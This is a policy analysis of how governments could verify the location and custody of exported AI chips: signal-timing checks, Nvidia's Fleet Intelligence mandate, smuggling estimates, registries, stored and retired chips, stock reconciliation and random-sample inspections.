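Signal timing relies on the fact that no message travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a random number to sign, as in an ordinary identity check, and times how long the signed answer takes to come back. The greatest possible distance to the chip is

distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server receives a chip's answer 10 milliseconds after sending it a message, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so a cautious regulator who can't be sure the whole route was fibre would use a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

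Suppose a server in Singapore is checking a chip that should be in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds through fibre and at least 13 by any route, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald as saying that the delay lets officials rule out a chip being farther away.

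Location checks are harder when the data centre is close to a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need to get a reply within about one millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China. Adding servers helps because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the area where the circles overlap can be much smaller than any one of them.

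The total also includes the time the chip takes to sign the number. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the true limit in fibre is 600 kilometres. The regulator can safely subtract those 4 milliseconds only if it knows that signing can't be done faster, so in practice the calculated circle is usually too large.

### What a fast answer proves

A fast, correctly signed answer shows that something holding the chip's key was within the circle when it answered. A slow answer shows much less, because the chip may be far away or the message may have taken a detour or waited in a busy network, so the server should send many messages and use the fastest reply.

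IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* introduced this method to many policymakers in 2024. A cheat can easily make a nearby chip seem distant but can't make a distant chip seem nearby, because its reply can't travel faster than light. IAPS researchers therefore consider the method much harder to falsify than satellite positioning, though less precise. The remaining ways to cheat mostly involve separating the key from the chip, or interfering with the software or the landmark server. Scher and Thiergart warned that a capable state with physical possession of a chip might extract its key.

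Even when nobody has falsified the result, a location check gives only a rough position. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, which corresponds to a signal round trip of about a third of a millisecond. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Johor. A registry that needs street addresses must therefore get them from the chip's holder.

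Nor does the check reveal who is using the chip remotely, and a chip that is switched off can't answer at all.

False alarms could become the main burden of location checks. If a regulator checks a million chips once a month and one check in a thousand fails for innocent reasons, it has 1,000 failures a month to explain. It could reduce the work by looking for patterns. Thirty failures scattered over thirty data centres are probably technical faults, but if 2,000 chips at one site stop responding on the same night, the regulator should call the site the next morning.

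### Tests and costs

Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100s, and companies already use the underlying identity check commercially. A demonstration with willing participants shows that the messages and signatures work, but not how the method would perform against an owner trying to defeat it, which is the case the bill is meant for.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* describes a way to identify a processor by measurable quirks of its hardware, which would remove the need for a stored key. In small-scale tests, the method recognised the same processors again with up to 100% accuracy. A national registry would be a far harder test, because the method would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips and keep recognising them as they aged.

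Signal timing seems cheap. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is under a dollar per chip for a million chips, though the estimate presumably excludes the cost of investigating failures. In September 2026 CSET also found it the cheapest of the options in the bill, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review. Audits cost more because they require travel. At an assumed $20,000 a visit, visiting 500 foreign sites once a year would cost $10 million annually.

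| Mechanism | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | The exact address and number of chips, including chips that are switched off | Out of date as soon as the inspector leaves |
| Attestation | The holder's own count, at every site at once | Depends on the holder's honesty |
| Signal timing | A maximum distance, as often as the regulator likes | Works only for a chip that is powered and connected |
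| Video inspection | A view of the racks without travel | Easier to stage than a visit |

The mechanisms work best together. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using signal timing first, then following up anomalies by video or in person. It also points out that signal timing gives little information before installation, while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This gap matters because a smuggler may prefer to divert new chips before they go online. The registry would need to set a deadline for newly delivered chips to respond to their first location check.

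### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has begun collecting some of this evidence itself. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed at the time that the tool could show which country a chip was in but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the tool will verify which chips they have and where, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*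 (2026) says the software is free, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it combines data from the servers with signal delays.

Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. A single very large cluster contains about as many. Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside the company has checked the figure. The announcement didn't give a starting date, a list of chip models or the consequences of refusing. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no disclosed penalties.

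Older chips may be harder to include. According to a secondhand report in Voltgrid News, Nvidia says the signed identity reports the tool relies on work only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 also has a key and has been used in a demonstration, so the limit probably comes from the tool's software, not the chip. Until Nvidia extends the tool to them, a neocloud's H100s will need audits or weaker evidence.

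The mandate may be most useful for revealing chips that never report. Nvidia knows what it ships and, for direct sales, to whom. If a neocloud buys 10,000 processors and only 9,100 ever report to Fleet Intelligence, someone can ask about the other 900. Signal timing alone wouldn't reveal them, because a server can't detect that a chip is missing without a record of which chips should report. IAPS recommended combining location checks with a central chip registry for a similar reason. A private tool leaves the comparison between shipped and reporting chips to a seller with a commercial interest in its customers, and Voltgrid News found no commitment to share data with the government outside audits.

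The mandate also leaves out all buyers other than neoclouds, including universities. An investigation by C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found that some restricted chips reach China through university purchases.

### How many chips are smuggled?

The most common estimate is that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, values them at $5 billion to $7 billion. If they were all H100s in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks at 40% utilisation. Tavenner's figure of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together would imply more than 300,000 in 2025, but the two estimates may use different methods, which could explain part of the apparent increase.

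Estimates of the smuggled share of China's computing power vary even more. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* puts it at 10% of capacity for training and 6% for running finished models, but cites higher estimates of 40% and 30%. Epoch AI put the share at about a third and possibly more than half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

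Investigators can document far less. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS's findings include 56 chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026, $6.48 million of similar purchases from an earlier investigation, and $13.4 million of processors that travelled through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. These add up to about $22 million, less than 0.5% of the lower estimate for 2024 alone. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and some of those shipments may have been legal. It also examined the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips, but those imports do not by themselves show smuggling.

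Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae. Nvidia has an interest in low estimates, and the bill's supporters have an interest in high ones. The gap between $22 million and several billion mostly reflects how little anyone can observe after the first sale. A registry with location checks would narrow that gap, whichever side is right. If the checks found nearly all exported chips, that would be the best evidence Nvidia could offer.

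Southeast Asia gets most of the attention because it imports so many AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire ranks four of the region's countries among the world's eight biggest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies, with Singapore third and Malaysia fourth. He calls the region a massive smuggling hub. Smuggling could explain the high imports, but so could the region's boom in data centres, including those that rent chips to Chinese companies without the chips going to China.

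### Megaspeed and the criminal cases

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite New York Times reporting that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Megaspeed says it follows export rules and will cooperate with the American authorities, according to Infobae.

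On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. The listing reflects the government's suspicion and did not require a trial. No court is known to have found that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

The same caution applies to recent prosecutions. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that recent criminal cases over chip smuggling "allege troubling facts", citing a Justice Department case from March 2026 as an example. An indictment sets out what prosecutors intend to prove, and the quantities in it can shrink before a verdict or guilty plea. Counts of smuggled chips based on court records should therefore separate charges from convictions.

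A registry of owners would have done little to settle the allegations against Megaspeed, because it could have listed the correct owner even if the chips were in China. If the allegations are false, a dated record of location checks on each chip would have been the quickest way for the company to defend itself.

### Would the checks work, and would buyers accept them?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. But according to Infobae, Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't confirm his account. The November mandate makes it hard to argue that location checks are technically impossible, at least for Nvidia's newest chips,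 but how well the checks resist cheating is still uncertain.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, accepts in *The Chip Security Act* that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is convincing if a cheat has to open each chip to get at its key, because the work grows with every chip, but much less so if one software flaw can be used on all of them with almost no extra work. The case for the bill therefore depends on how well manufacturers protect the keys and how fast they fix flaws.

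Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* focuses more on how attackers could exploit the mechanism. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in 1994. The bill's text does rule out requiring kill switches, as supporters point out in Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The comparison with Clipper is also loose, because that device gave access to private conversations, while a location check needs only a signature and a measured delay. But attackers can probe any software that answers outside messages, and a flaw in it could affect every chip that runs it.

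Foreign buyers may also distrust hardware that reports to Washington. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI warns that allies already have concerns about American technology, and objects to a version of the bill that mentioned "workload verification methods" (checks on what customers compute). The June 2026 amendment doesn't contain that phrase, but it directs the department to study other ways of preventing unauthorised use, so nervous customers might expect such checks to return.

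The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that companies, not the government, would show that their chips are where they should be, and that sites without an internet connection could choose audits. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* also replies, arguing that location checks needn't monitor what users do and could support "trusted trade". The amendment takes a step toward such trade by asking the department to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that have a mechanism. Buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might well accept a signed message once a day if it meant getting chips sooner.

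### A list worth stealing

These replies cover the check itself but not what happens to the results. With a database that lists the address of every exported chip, thieves could choose which buildings to rob, foreign intelligence services whom to bribe, and military planners which sites to strike first. Competitors could also learn a cloud company's expansion plans. An intruder who could change entries might do more damage than one who copied them, for example by marking 2,000 missing chips as present.

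Under the June amendment, the department should prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it assesses later enhancements to the mechanisms. The amendment doesn't specify how the department would protect the optional record of locations and end users, which would be the most valuable target.

A registry can lower the risk by storing less data. To show that a chip isn't in China, it needs only the date and result of the last successful check, so it can delete the measured delays. It could store the country centrally and leave the street address with the holder, who would have to produce it within a day if asked. It could also keep serial numbers and sites in separate systems, so that someone who broke into one wouldn't learn which building held which chips. Each of these steps slows some investigations. Asking a suspected holder for the address also warns it, so inspectors would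 need a sealed copy that they could open with a second official's approval.

A large site, such as a campus with 100,000 accelerators, gains less from secrecy because satellite images and planning documents already show where it is, though its owner may still want to hide how many chips are inside. Secrecy matters more for a university with 150 chips in a basement or a reseller with a full warehouse, since their addresses are harder to find and they have fewer guards. The registry could therefore apply its strictest access rules to small sites and stored stock, even though they hold only a small part of a country's computing power.

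## Chips that are stored, idle, repaired or retired

A regulator will struggle to check what is in a reseller's warehouse, because stored chips draw no power, send no messages and earn no money from customers. Thieves may have trouble finding the warehouse, but if someone does remove 500 chips, the regulator may have no reason to ask about them until the next physical count.

### What outsiders can observe

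A chip leaves different traces depending on its status:

| Status | Meaning | Power use | Network traffic | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | It has left one site and not yet reached the next | None | None | Carrier's documents, and customs forms at a border |
| Stored | It is at a recorded site but not connected for use | None | None | A receipt on arrival, then nothing |
| Installed and working | It is connected and computing | High | Frequent | Electricity and customer bills |
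| Installed but idle | It is in its rack, but switched off or without work | None to moderate | None to little | The operator's own inventory |
| In repair | It is out of service because of a fault | Only during tests | Only during tests | Repair and shipping records |
| Retired | Its holder doesn't intend to use it again | None | None | An entry in the accounts, perhaps a sale |
| Destroyed | Nobody can make it compute again | None | None | A certificate, if someone issued one |

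The difference between a stored chip and a retired one is mostly the holder's intention, which inspectors cannot see. A company may write off a chip in June and reinstall it in September because demand has risen. All of the holder's duties should therefore continue after a chip is retired and end only when it is destroyed.

### Why nobody has to report anything

Suppose a cloud company unplugs 2,000 H100s to make room for newer chips and locks them in a storeroom in the same building. It hasn't sold them or changed their address, so it has no transfer or relocation to report. The chips stop responding to location checks because they have no power, and when the regulator asks why, the company truthfully says they are in storage.

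Once a holder declares chips stored, the regulator expects them not to respond to location checks. If an employee secretly sells 400 of them in August, the checks give the same results as in July. A dishonest holder can also exploit this by declaring chips "stored" shortly before shipping them abroad.

A registry could make this harder by requiring holders to report when they put chips into storage and by setting an expiry date on the "stored" status. Holders might have to recount stored chips every 90 days and show any of them to an inspector at short notice. This would be a nuisance for companies with a lot of spare stock, but counting boxes in a locked room takes much less work than counting chips in running servers.

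### Chips waiting for electricity

In 2026, a shortage of electricity made chip storage a more serious problem. It had seemed minor before, because accelerators were scarce and expensive and their owners wanted them running immediately. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, describes "dark GPUs", chips that a company has bought but can't switch on or fully use because of problems such as too little power, unfinished buildings or poor system design.

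The best-documented case is Amazon. *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Business Insider obtained internal e-mails from August 2026. According to the e-mails, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was expected to receive $5 billion of Nvidia server racks that month and another $3 billion a month for the foreseeable future. Some sites had room for more racks but no power for them, so finished equipment waited in intermediate warehouses. At least one team had no clear way to move its incoming racks to a data centre.

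These figures are projected deliveries, not a count of stored servers. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* (2026) reports that the number of stored servers, their value and how long they will be stored are not public. Amazon denies that it lacks an overall plan. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, the company says that keeping finished hardware near its destination is good practice and that it has systems for tracking this hardware.

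Even part of one month's deliveries would provide a lot of computing power. Each of these racks contains 72 processors and needs up to 142 kilowatts. At an assumed $4 million a rack, $5 billion buys 1,250 racks, which hold 90,000 processors and would need up to about 178 megawatts. Each processor is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so together they would equal roughly 225,000 H100s. Under the American draft's definition of a cluster, none of them would be reportable until somebody connected the racks.

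Amazon's new procedure also means that a sale report might not give the racks' final address. According to Báo Mới, AWS previously took ownership when the finished racks reached the data centre, so one report could have given both the new owner and the final address. Now AWS can become the owner while the racks are in a warehouse. Their later move to the data centre is a relocation, not a sale, so someone independent of the holder, such as an outside warehouse company, has to confirm it.

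A deadline for new chips to complete their first location check would also flag many honest companies if their buildings had no power. The registry could extend the deadline for companies that allow a physical count of their chips at the warehouse.

Nobody has a reliable total for the industry. Ed Zitron, an analyst and critic of the AI boom, estimated in September 2026 that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips might be in storage or without power. That is roughly the $220 billion Amazon expected to spend on capital investments of every kind in 2026. Zitron's estimate may well be too high, but Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of the power they need through 2028, which suggests that stored chips will be common for some time.

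### Repairs as cover

When an accelerator fails, a technician usually replaces it with a spare. The spare's status changes from stored to installed, and the faulty chip's status changes from installed to in repair. If the manufacturer later sends back a replacement with a different identity, the registry needs another entry.

How often chips fail matters because a smuggler can disguise missing chips as broken ones. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald estimated a failure rate of about 5% a year in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They had no direct data for export-controlled chips, so they started from Nvidia's specification for the A100, the H100's predecessor, which implies one failure per chip every 108 years. Older chips in the Titan supercomputer had failed about five times as often as their specification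 implied, so Fist and Grunewald assumed the same for the A100.

The measured rate now looks much lower. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. That is only about five chips a year at one site, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

In a registry of a million chips, an annual replacement rate of 0.45% means 4,500 replacements a year, and a rate of 5% means 50,000. If a smuggling ring disguised 10,000 chips as failures, the total would more than triple at the lower rate, which should be noticeable, but would rise by only a fifth at the higher rate, which could be mistaken for a year with unusually many failures. A registry therefore needs good failure statistics for each chip model before it can be used to identify holders that report too many failures. At the lower rate, a company with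 100,000 chips would expect about 450 failures a year and would have to explain a report of 3,000.

Manufacturers can help track faulty chips because they receive many of them. As with a sale, a returned chip should stay registered to its holder until the manufacturer confirms receiving it.

### Retirement and proof of destruction

Retirement will eventually matter more than repair. If holders replace chips after five years, 200,000 chips from a stable stock of a million will retire each year, at least four times as many as break. No public count seems to exist of how many retired accelerators are resold, stored or scrapped, so a regulator would at first have no normal figure to compare with a holder's claims.

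When a chip is sold, the buyer can confirm that they now hold it, but no buyer can confirm that a chip was destroyed, so a holder can hide one by reporting that it has been shredded. For good proof of destruction, a chip that still works would sign a dated message with its private key on the day it is destroyed. Someone independent of the holder would then read the chip's physical mark and watch a machine destroy the processor itself, since a technician can move a working processor from a ruined circuit board to a good one. Finally, the registry would close the entry.

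A broken chip may be unable to produce a digital signature but still be repairable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use in an unmonitored facility. At an assumed $500 a chip, this would cost about $2 million a year if 4,500 chips failed annually and $25 million if 50,000 did. Governments would have to pay more than repair shops would. They would also have to check each chip's identity carefully, or people would hand in worthless chips with the serial numbers of good ones.

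Buying back retired chips that still work would cost far more, so for those the registry mostly has to rely on recording the resale.

Inspectors could also check afterwards that chips were destroyed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors can only check destroyed chips if something remains of them, so recyclers might have to keep the marked fragments for six months.

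### The stock balance

Nuclear inspectors have a method for material that sits in a store and gives no sign of whether it is all there. They work out how much a plant ought to have and compare it with how much it does have. For chips, this adds retirements to the quarterly check against purchases and sales:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − retirements

and a physical count gives the difference. In nuclear accounting the difference is called "material unaccounted for". A chip registry should subtract only retirements that ended in proven destruction, because a retired chip in a cupboard is still there to be counted.

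Reconciliation means comparing the record with a count of the chips and explaining any differences. Suppose a company starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000, ships 3,000 to buyers and destroys 100. It should have 21,900, but it counts 21,870, so 30 are unaccounted for. Its repair records show that 22 of these were at the manufacturer on the day of the count. Once the manufacturer confirms this, the company has to find the other eight or report them lost.

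Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. A plant that processes uranium or plutonium can't measure it exactly, so its records and its measured stock will always differ somewhat, and inspectors have to judge whether the difference is larger than the measuring error. Chips can be counted, so once an honest holder has explained which ones were in transit or in repair, the count should match the records.

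But a difference of zero doesn't prove that the records are accurate. If 50 new chips left without a record and 50 old ones arrived without one, the total would still be correct. The holder should therefore list chips by model and serial number, which would show both errors. It should also count all its sites on the same day, so that it can't move the same 2,000 chips between sites and count them more than once.

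A government can do the same calculation for the whole country, counting production and imports as receipts, and exports as shipments. This can reveal chips that one company reports shipping but another never records receiving, even when each company's records balance.

### What is 1% worth?

Losing track of even 1% of registered chips could leave enough for a large training run. In a registry of a million H100 equivalents, 1% is 10,000 chips. At 40% utilisation they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 289 days, or one of 10^25 in about 29. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, since a tiny percentage of the nuclear material a large plant handles in a year can be enough for a bomb.

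The 289-day figure assumes that all 10,000 chips are in one cluster that runs without a break. Rahman puts the longest worthwhile run at about four and a half months, and finishing 10^26 operations in that time would take about 21,000 chips, or 2.1% of the registry. A government that mainly cares about competitive runs of that size could therefore accept a difference slightly above 1%, but even 1% is too much for a government that cares about runs of 10^25 operations.

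The limit should also apply to the running total of missing chips. If 0.4% goes missing each year, that total exceeds 21,000 in the sixth year, even if every annual difference is below the limit.

### Checking a sample

A full count by government inspectors would be expensive, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If a share p of the recorded chips is absent, then

chance of finding at least one absence in n checks = 1 − (1 − p)^n

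With p at 1%, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, which is about 95%. The number of checks depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the registry:

| Share of recorded chips absent | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Ten thousand missing chips are 1% of a registry of one million but only 0.1% of a registry of ten million, so the larger registry needs ten times as many checks to have the same chance of finding one of them.

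The calculation also relies on several assumptions, and a cheat could attack any of them:

- **The list is complete.** A chip that never entered the registry can't be drawn.
- **Access is honest.** The inspector sees the chip that the draw selected, without the holder first offering a reason to pick another. A claim that the chip is "in repair" counts as an absence until someone confirms it.
- **Nobody can swap identities.** If a holder can put a missing chip's serial number on another chip, 300 checks may find nothing at all.
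- **The notice is short.** The holder has no time to borrow or retrieve the chip.
- **Each chip is drawn separately.** Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 500 sites and five of the sites are empty. Drawing 300 chips from the whole list finds the problem 95% of the time. Visiting ten random sites and checking 30 chips at each finds it only about 10% of the time, because the inspectors will probably not visit an empty site.

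If these assumptions hold and all 300 chips in a sample are where they should be, a government can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of chips overall are absent. Inspectors can conclude much less from one absence, because a few records will always be wrong for innocent reasons. If six of the 300 are absent, the true share of absent chips is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%, and inspectors have to find out whether the six have anything in common.

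### Fist and Grunewald's proposal

*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) proposed an early sampling programme for AI chips. Sellers would register each controlled chip with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and notify it of second-hand sales, losses and destruction. BIS would then check a random sample of chips to see whether the listed owners still had them. The paper estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on the scale of a supercomputer.

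That October, Fist and Grunewald described how inspections would work. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips at random from the registry and tell their owners to submit them for inspection. The cheapest method would be to mail them to one of about 30 American commercial offices abroad. Staff would check each chip's identity, look for tampering, examine the shipping receipt and return the chip within a day or two. If an owner couldn't produce a chip, BIS could investigate the owner and previous owners, visit the site or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

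One proposal for checking exported chips assumes a stock of one million and aims for 90% confidence of detecting 10,000 missing ones. This takes 229 checks, or about 460 a year if the government wants that confidence in every six-month period. The proposal rounds this to one chip in 2,000 each year. It would check trusted cloud companies less often than risky buyers and might exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer.

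Posting chips is particularly useful for checking those in storage, because an owner can post a chip that has been in a box for a year, while a location check can't reach it. Each chip in the sample also costs about the same to check wherever it is, so inspectors don't need to save on travel by concentrating their checks at a few sites.

The programme would be a small burden on data centres whose chips are easy to remove. Even at the measured replacement rate of 0.45% a year, operators already replace nine of every 2,000 chips, and the programme would add one more. But Fist and Grunewald were writing about chips that fit in a small parcel. Removing one processor from a liquid-cooled rack of 72 is probably much more disruptive, so it might be better for an inspector to visit the data centre.

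The deadline is the weakest part of the scheme. The 2026 IAPS version suggests 24 to 48 hours, so that a chip in a forbidden country couldn't be returned in time. Fist and Grunewald expected a return shipment to be either detectable or impractical. That seems optimistic for a single chip, since an airline passenger can carry one in a suitcase from southern China to Singapore in an afternoon. The smuggler would still have to know where the chip was and get it back from its buyer, which becomes hard when the draw keeps selecting chips sold to different buyers.

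Inspectors can also be deceived by fake hardware. American prosecutors alleged in a 2026 indictment that three men linked to the server company Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to IAPS, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to satisfy inspectors, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. IAPS recommends checking the credentials of everyone present at an inspection and testing that the equipment works.

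A dummy is especially convincing in a warehouse, where nobody expects a server to be on. Inspectors could take a few chips to a test bench and check whether each can sign a message. For racks that need liquid cooling, they might have to put seals on the crates and test the chips when the holder installs the racks.

### Chips sold before the registry opens

A sample drawn from a registry misses any chip that isn't listed, and a new registry would begin with millions of chips unlisted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that governments collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, trace the buyers and send inspectors to suspicious sites. It argues that even secret government projects will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

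*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that its proposed census of older chips could fairly easily reach very high coverage. A few multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export rules already require these companies to keep records. Some older chips could perhaps be recalled and fitted with better security.

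The case for a census is convincing for most chips, but not for the ones a government most wants to find. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled into China in 2024. The holders of those chips won't answer a census. A census that found 98% of five million chips would miss 100,000, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

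Honest holders also need a reason to enrol chips with a doubtful history. A university that bought 50 chips from a reseller that has since closed may leave them off the registry if enrolling them would lead to an investigation. Waiving penalties for missing paperwork for a few months, then allowing manufacturers to service only enrolled chips, would encourage holders to enrol. Smugglers might use this period to launder stolen chips, so the registry should check every enrolment against reported thefts and the manufacturer's record of the first sale.

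Owners should be able to register stored chips with a physical mark and a photograph, provided each chip signs a message when it is first switched on.

### Should governments start now?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should begin tracking existing hardware even if they don't want to restrict AI today, because they may later decide that further development is too dangerous. To stop or slow it, they would need to find the chips. Chips that have spread to many small owners or hidden sites are difficult to gather up again, and nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips are too many. Barnett says that tracking them now costs relatively little. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strong restrictions.

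Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. That could be a reason to track new chips first and let the old stock become obsolete. If the world's stock grows from one million chips to ten million, the original million is only a tenth of the total, and many of those chips will have failed or been scrapped.

Barnett would answer that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the world's stock. A hundred thousand chips can do the same run whether they are 10% of that stock or 1%, and better algorithms make each chip more useful every year. This seems right as long as the chips still work and someone can afford the electricity. It also makes stored chips more important, because Barnett expects that some governments might stockpile hardware before a ban to use afterwards.

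The claim that tracking is cheap is less certain. Asking a few large companies for their inventories would cost little, but finding the chips they have already resold would cost more. Barnett's other proposals go well beyond a registry. One would limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead. This would keep chips where they are easy to track, but it would make universities and small companies dependent on a few suppliers.

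Another option is to make new chips work only if they can securely confirm their location. A chip in a warehouse still couldn't confirm its location, but a thief couldn't use it without revealing where it was. This wouldn't help with chips already sold.

### Evidence from outside the registry

Inspections of declared chips and sites can't find undeclared ones. By the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) routine inspections of known facilities in Iraq had failed to reveal a secret nuclear weapons programme. IAPS notes that the agency then began to use a much broader range of information about each country. A chip registry has at least three sources of such broader information.

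Factory output is the most useful record for tracking stored chips, because a factory made every chip, whatever its status now. If factories have produced 5 million chips, and the registry lists 4.5 million plus another 200,000 proven destroyed, then 300,000 are unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin monitoring chip factories within a year, using cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits.

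The accuracy of the total depends on how well inspectors know the share of chips that fail in manufacture. If they believe that 80% of the processors a factory makes are good enough to sell, but the true figure is 81%, the factory could produce an extra 12,500 sellable chips without their knowledge for every million they expect. That is more than the 10,000 that the sampling programme is meant to detect.

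**Electricity use** reveals only chips that are running, and gives only a rough count of them. According to TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, Nvidia told journalists that at most 70% of the power an AI data centre draws goes to AI work. Cooling and power conversion take another 20%, and badly configured racks, failures and restarts take 10%, but total losses can reach 40%. At an assumed kilowatt per chip, a site that draws 100 megawatts could be running anything from 60,000 to 70,000 chips, a range as wide as the 10,000-chip cluster that the regulator wants to find.

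The utility's records may not cover all the power either. Saxena (2026) reports in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* that the AI infrastructure company Crusoe built a 300-megawatt gas plant to supplement the grid at its Abilene campus in Texas. Some other projects generate all their electricity on site. A regulator would also need to ask for records of fuel purchases, or put sensors on the chips' power supply, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes.

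Electricity use is better evidence of undeclared chips than of missing ones. If a site declares 20,000 accelerators but draws enough power for 60,000, its declaration is almost certainly false. A site that declares 60,000 but draws enough power for only 20,000 is harder to judge, because the other 40,000 may be missing or may be waiting for a grid connection, as at Amazon's sites.

**Whistleblowers** can report things that meters don't record, such as an instruction to relabel a crate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends giving inspectors broad powers to interview people and collect tips. It also recommends random, short-notice inspections that include storage sites. Barnett also wants legal protection for employees who come forward. But fewer people see inside a storeroom than a busy data hall, and one person may be able to sell 50 chips from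 a cupboard, whereas taking 10,000 out of use and loading them into a lorry probably requires dozens of people.

Satellite images add little here, because a warehouse of accelerators looks like a warehouse of anything else.

### Who would do the inspecting?

BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 across all the goods it controls, about 90% of them after shipment. Fist and Grunewald's programme would inspect one chip in 2,000 each year, which means 500 inspections for a stock of one million chips and 5,000 for ten million. AWS and Nvidia plan to install two million more processors in AWS data centres around the world in 2027 and 2028. At that rate, these would require 1,000 inspections a year for a single customer, though many of the chips will be in the United States, outside an export programme.

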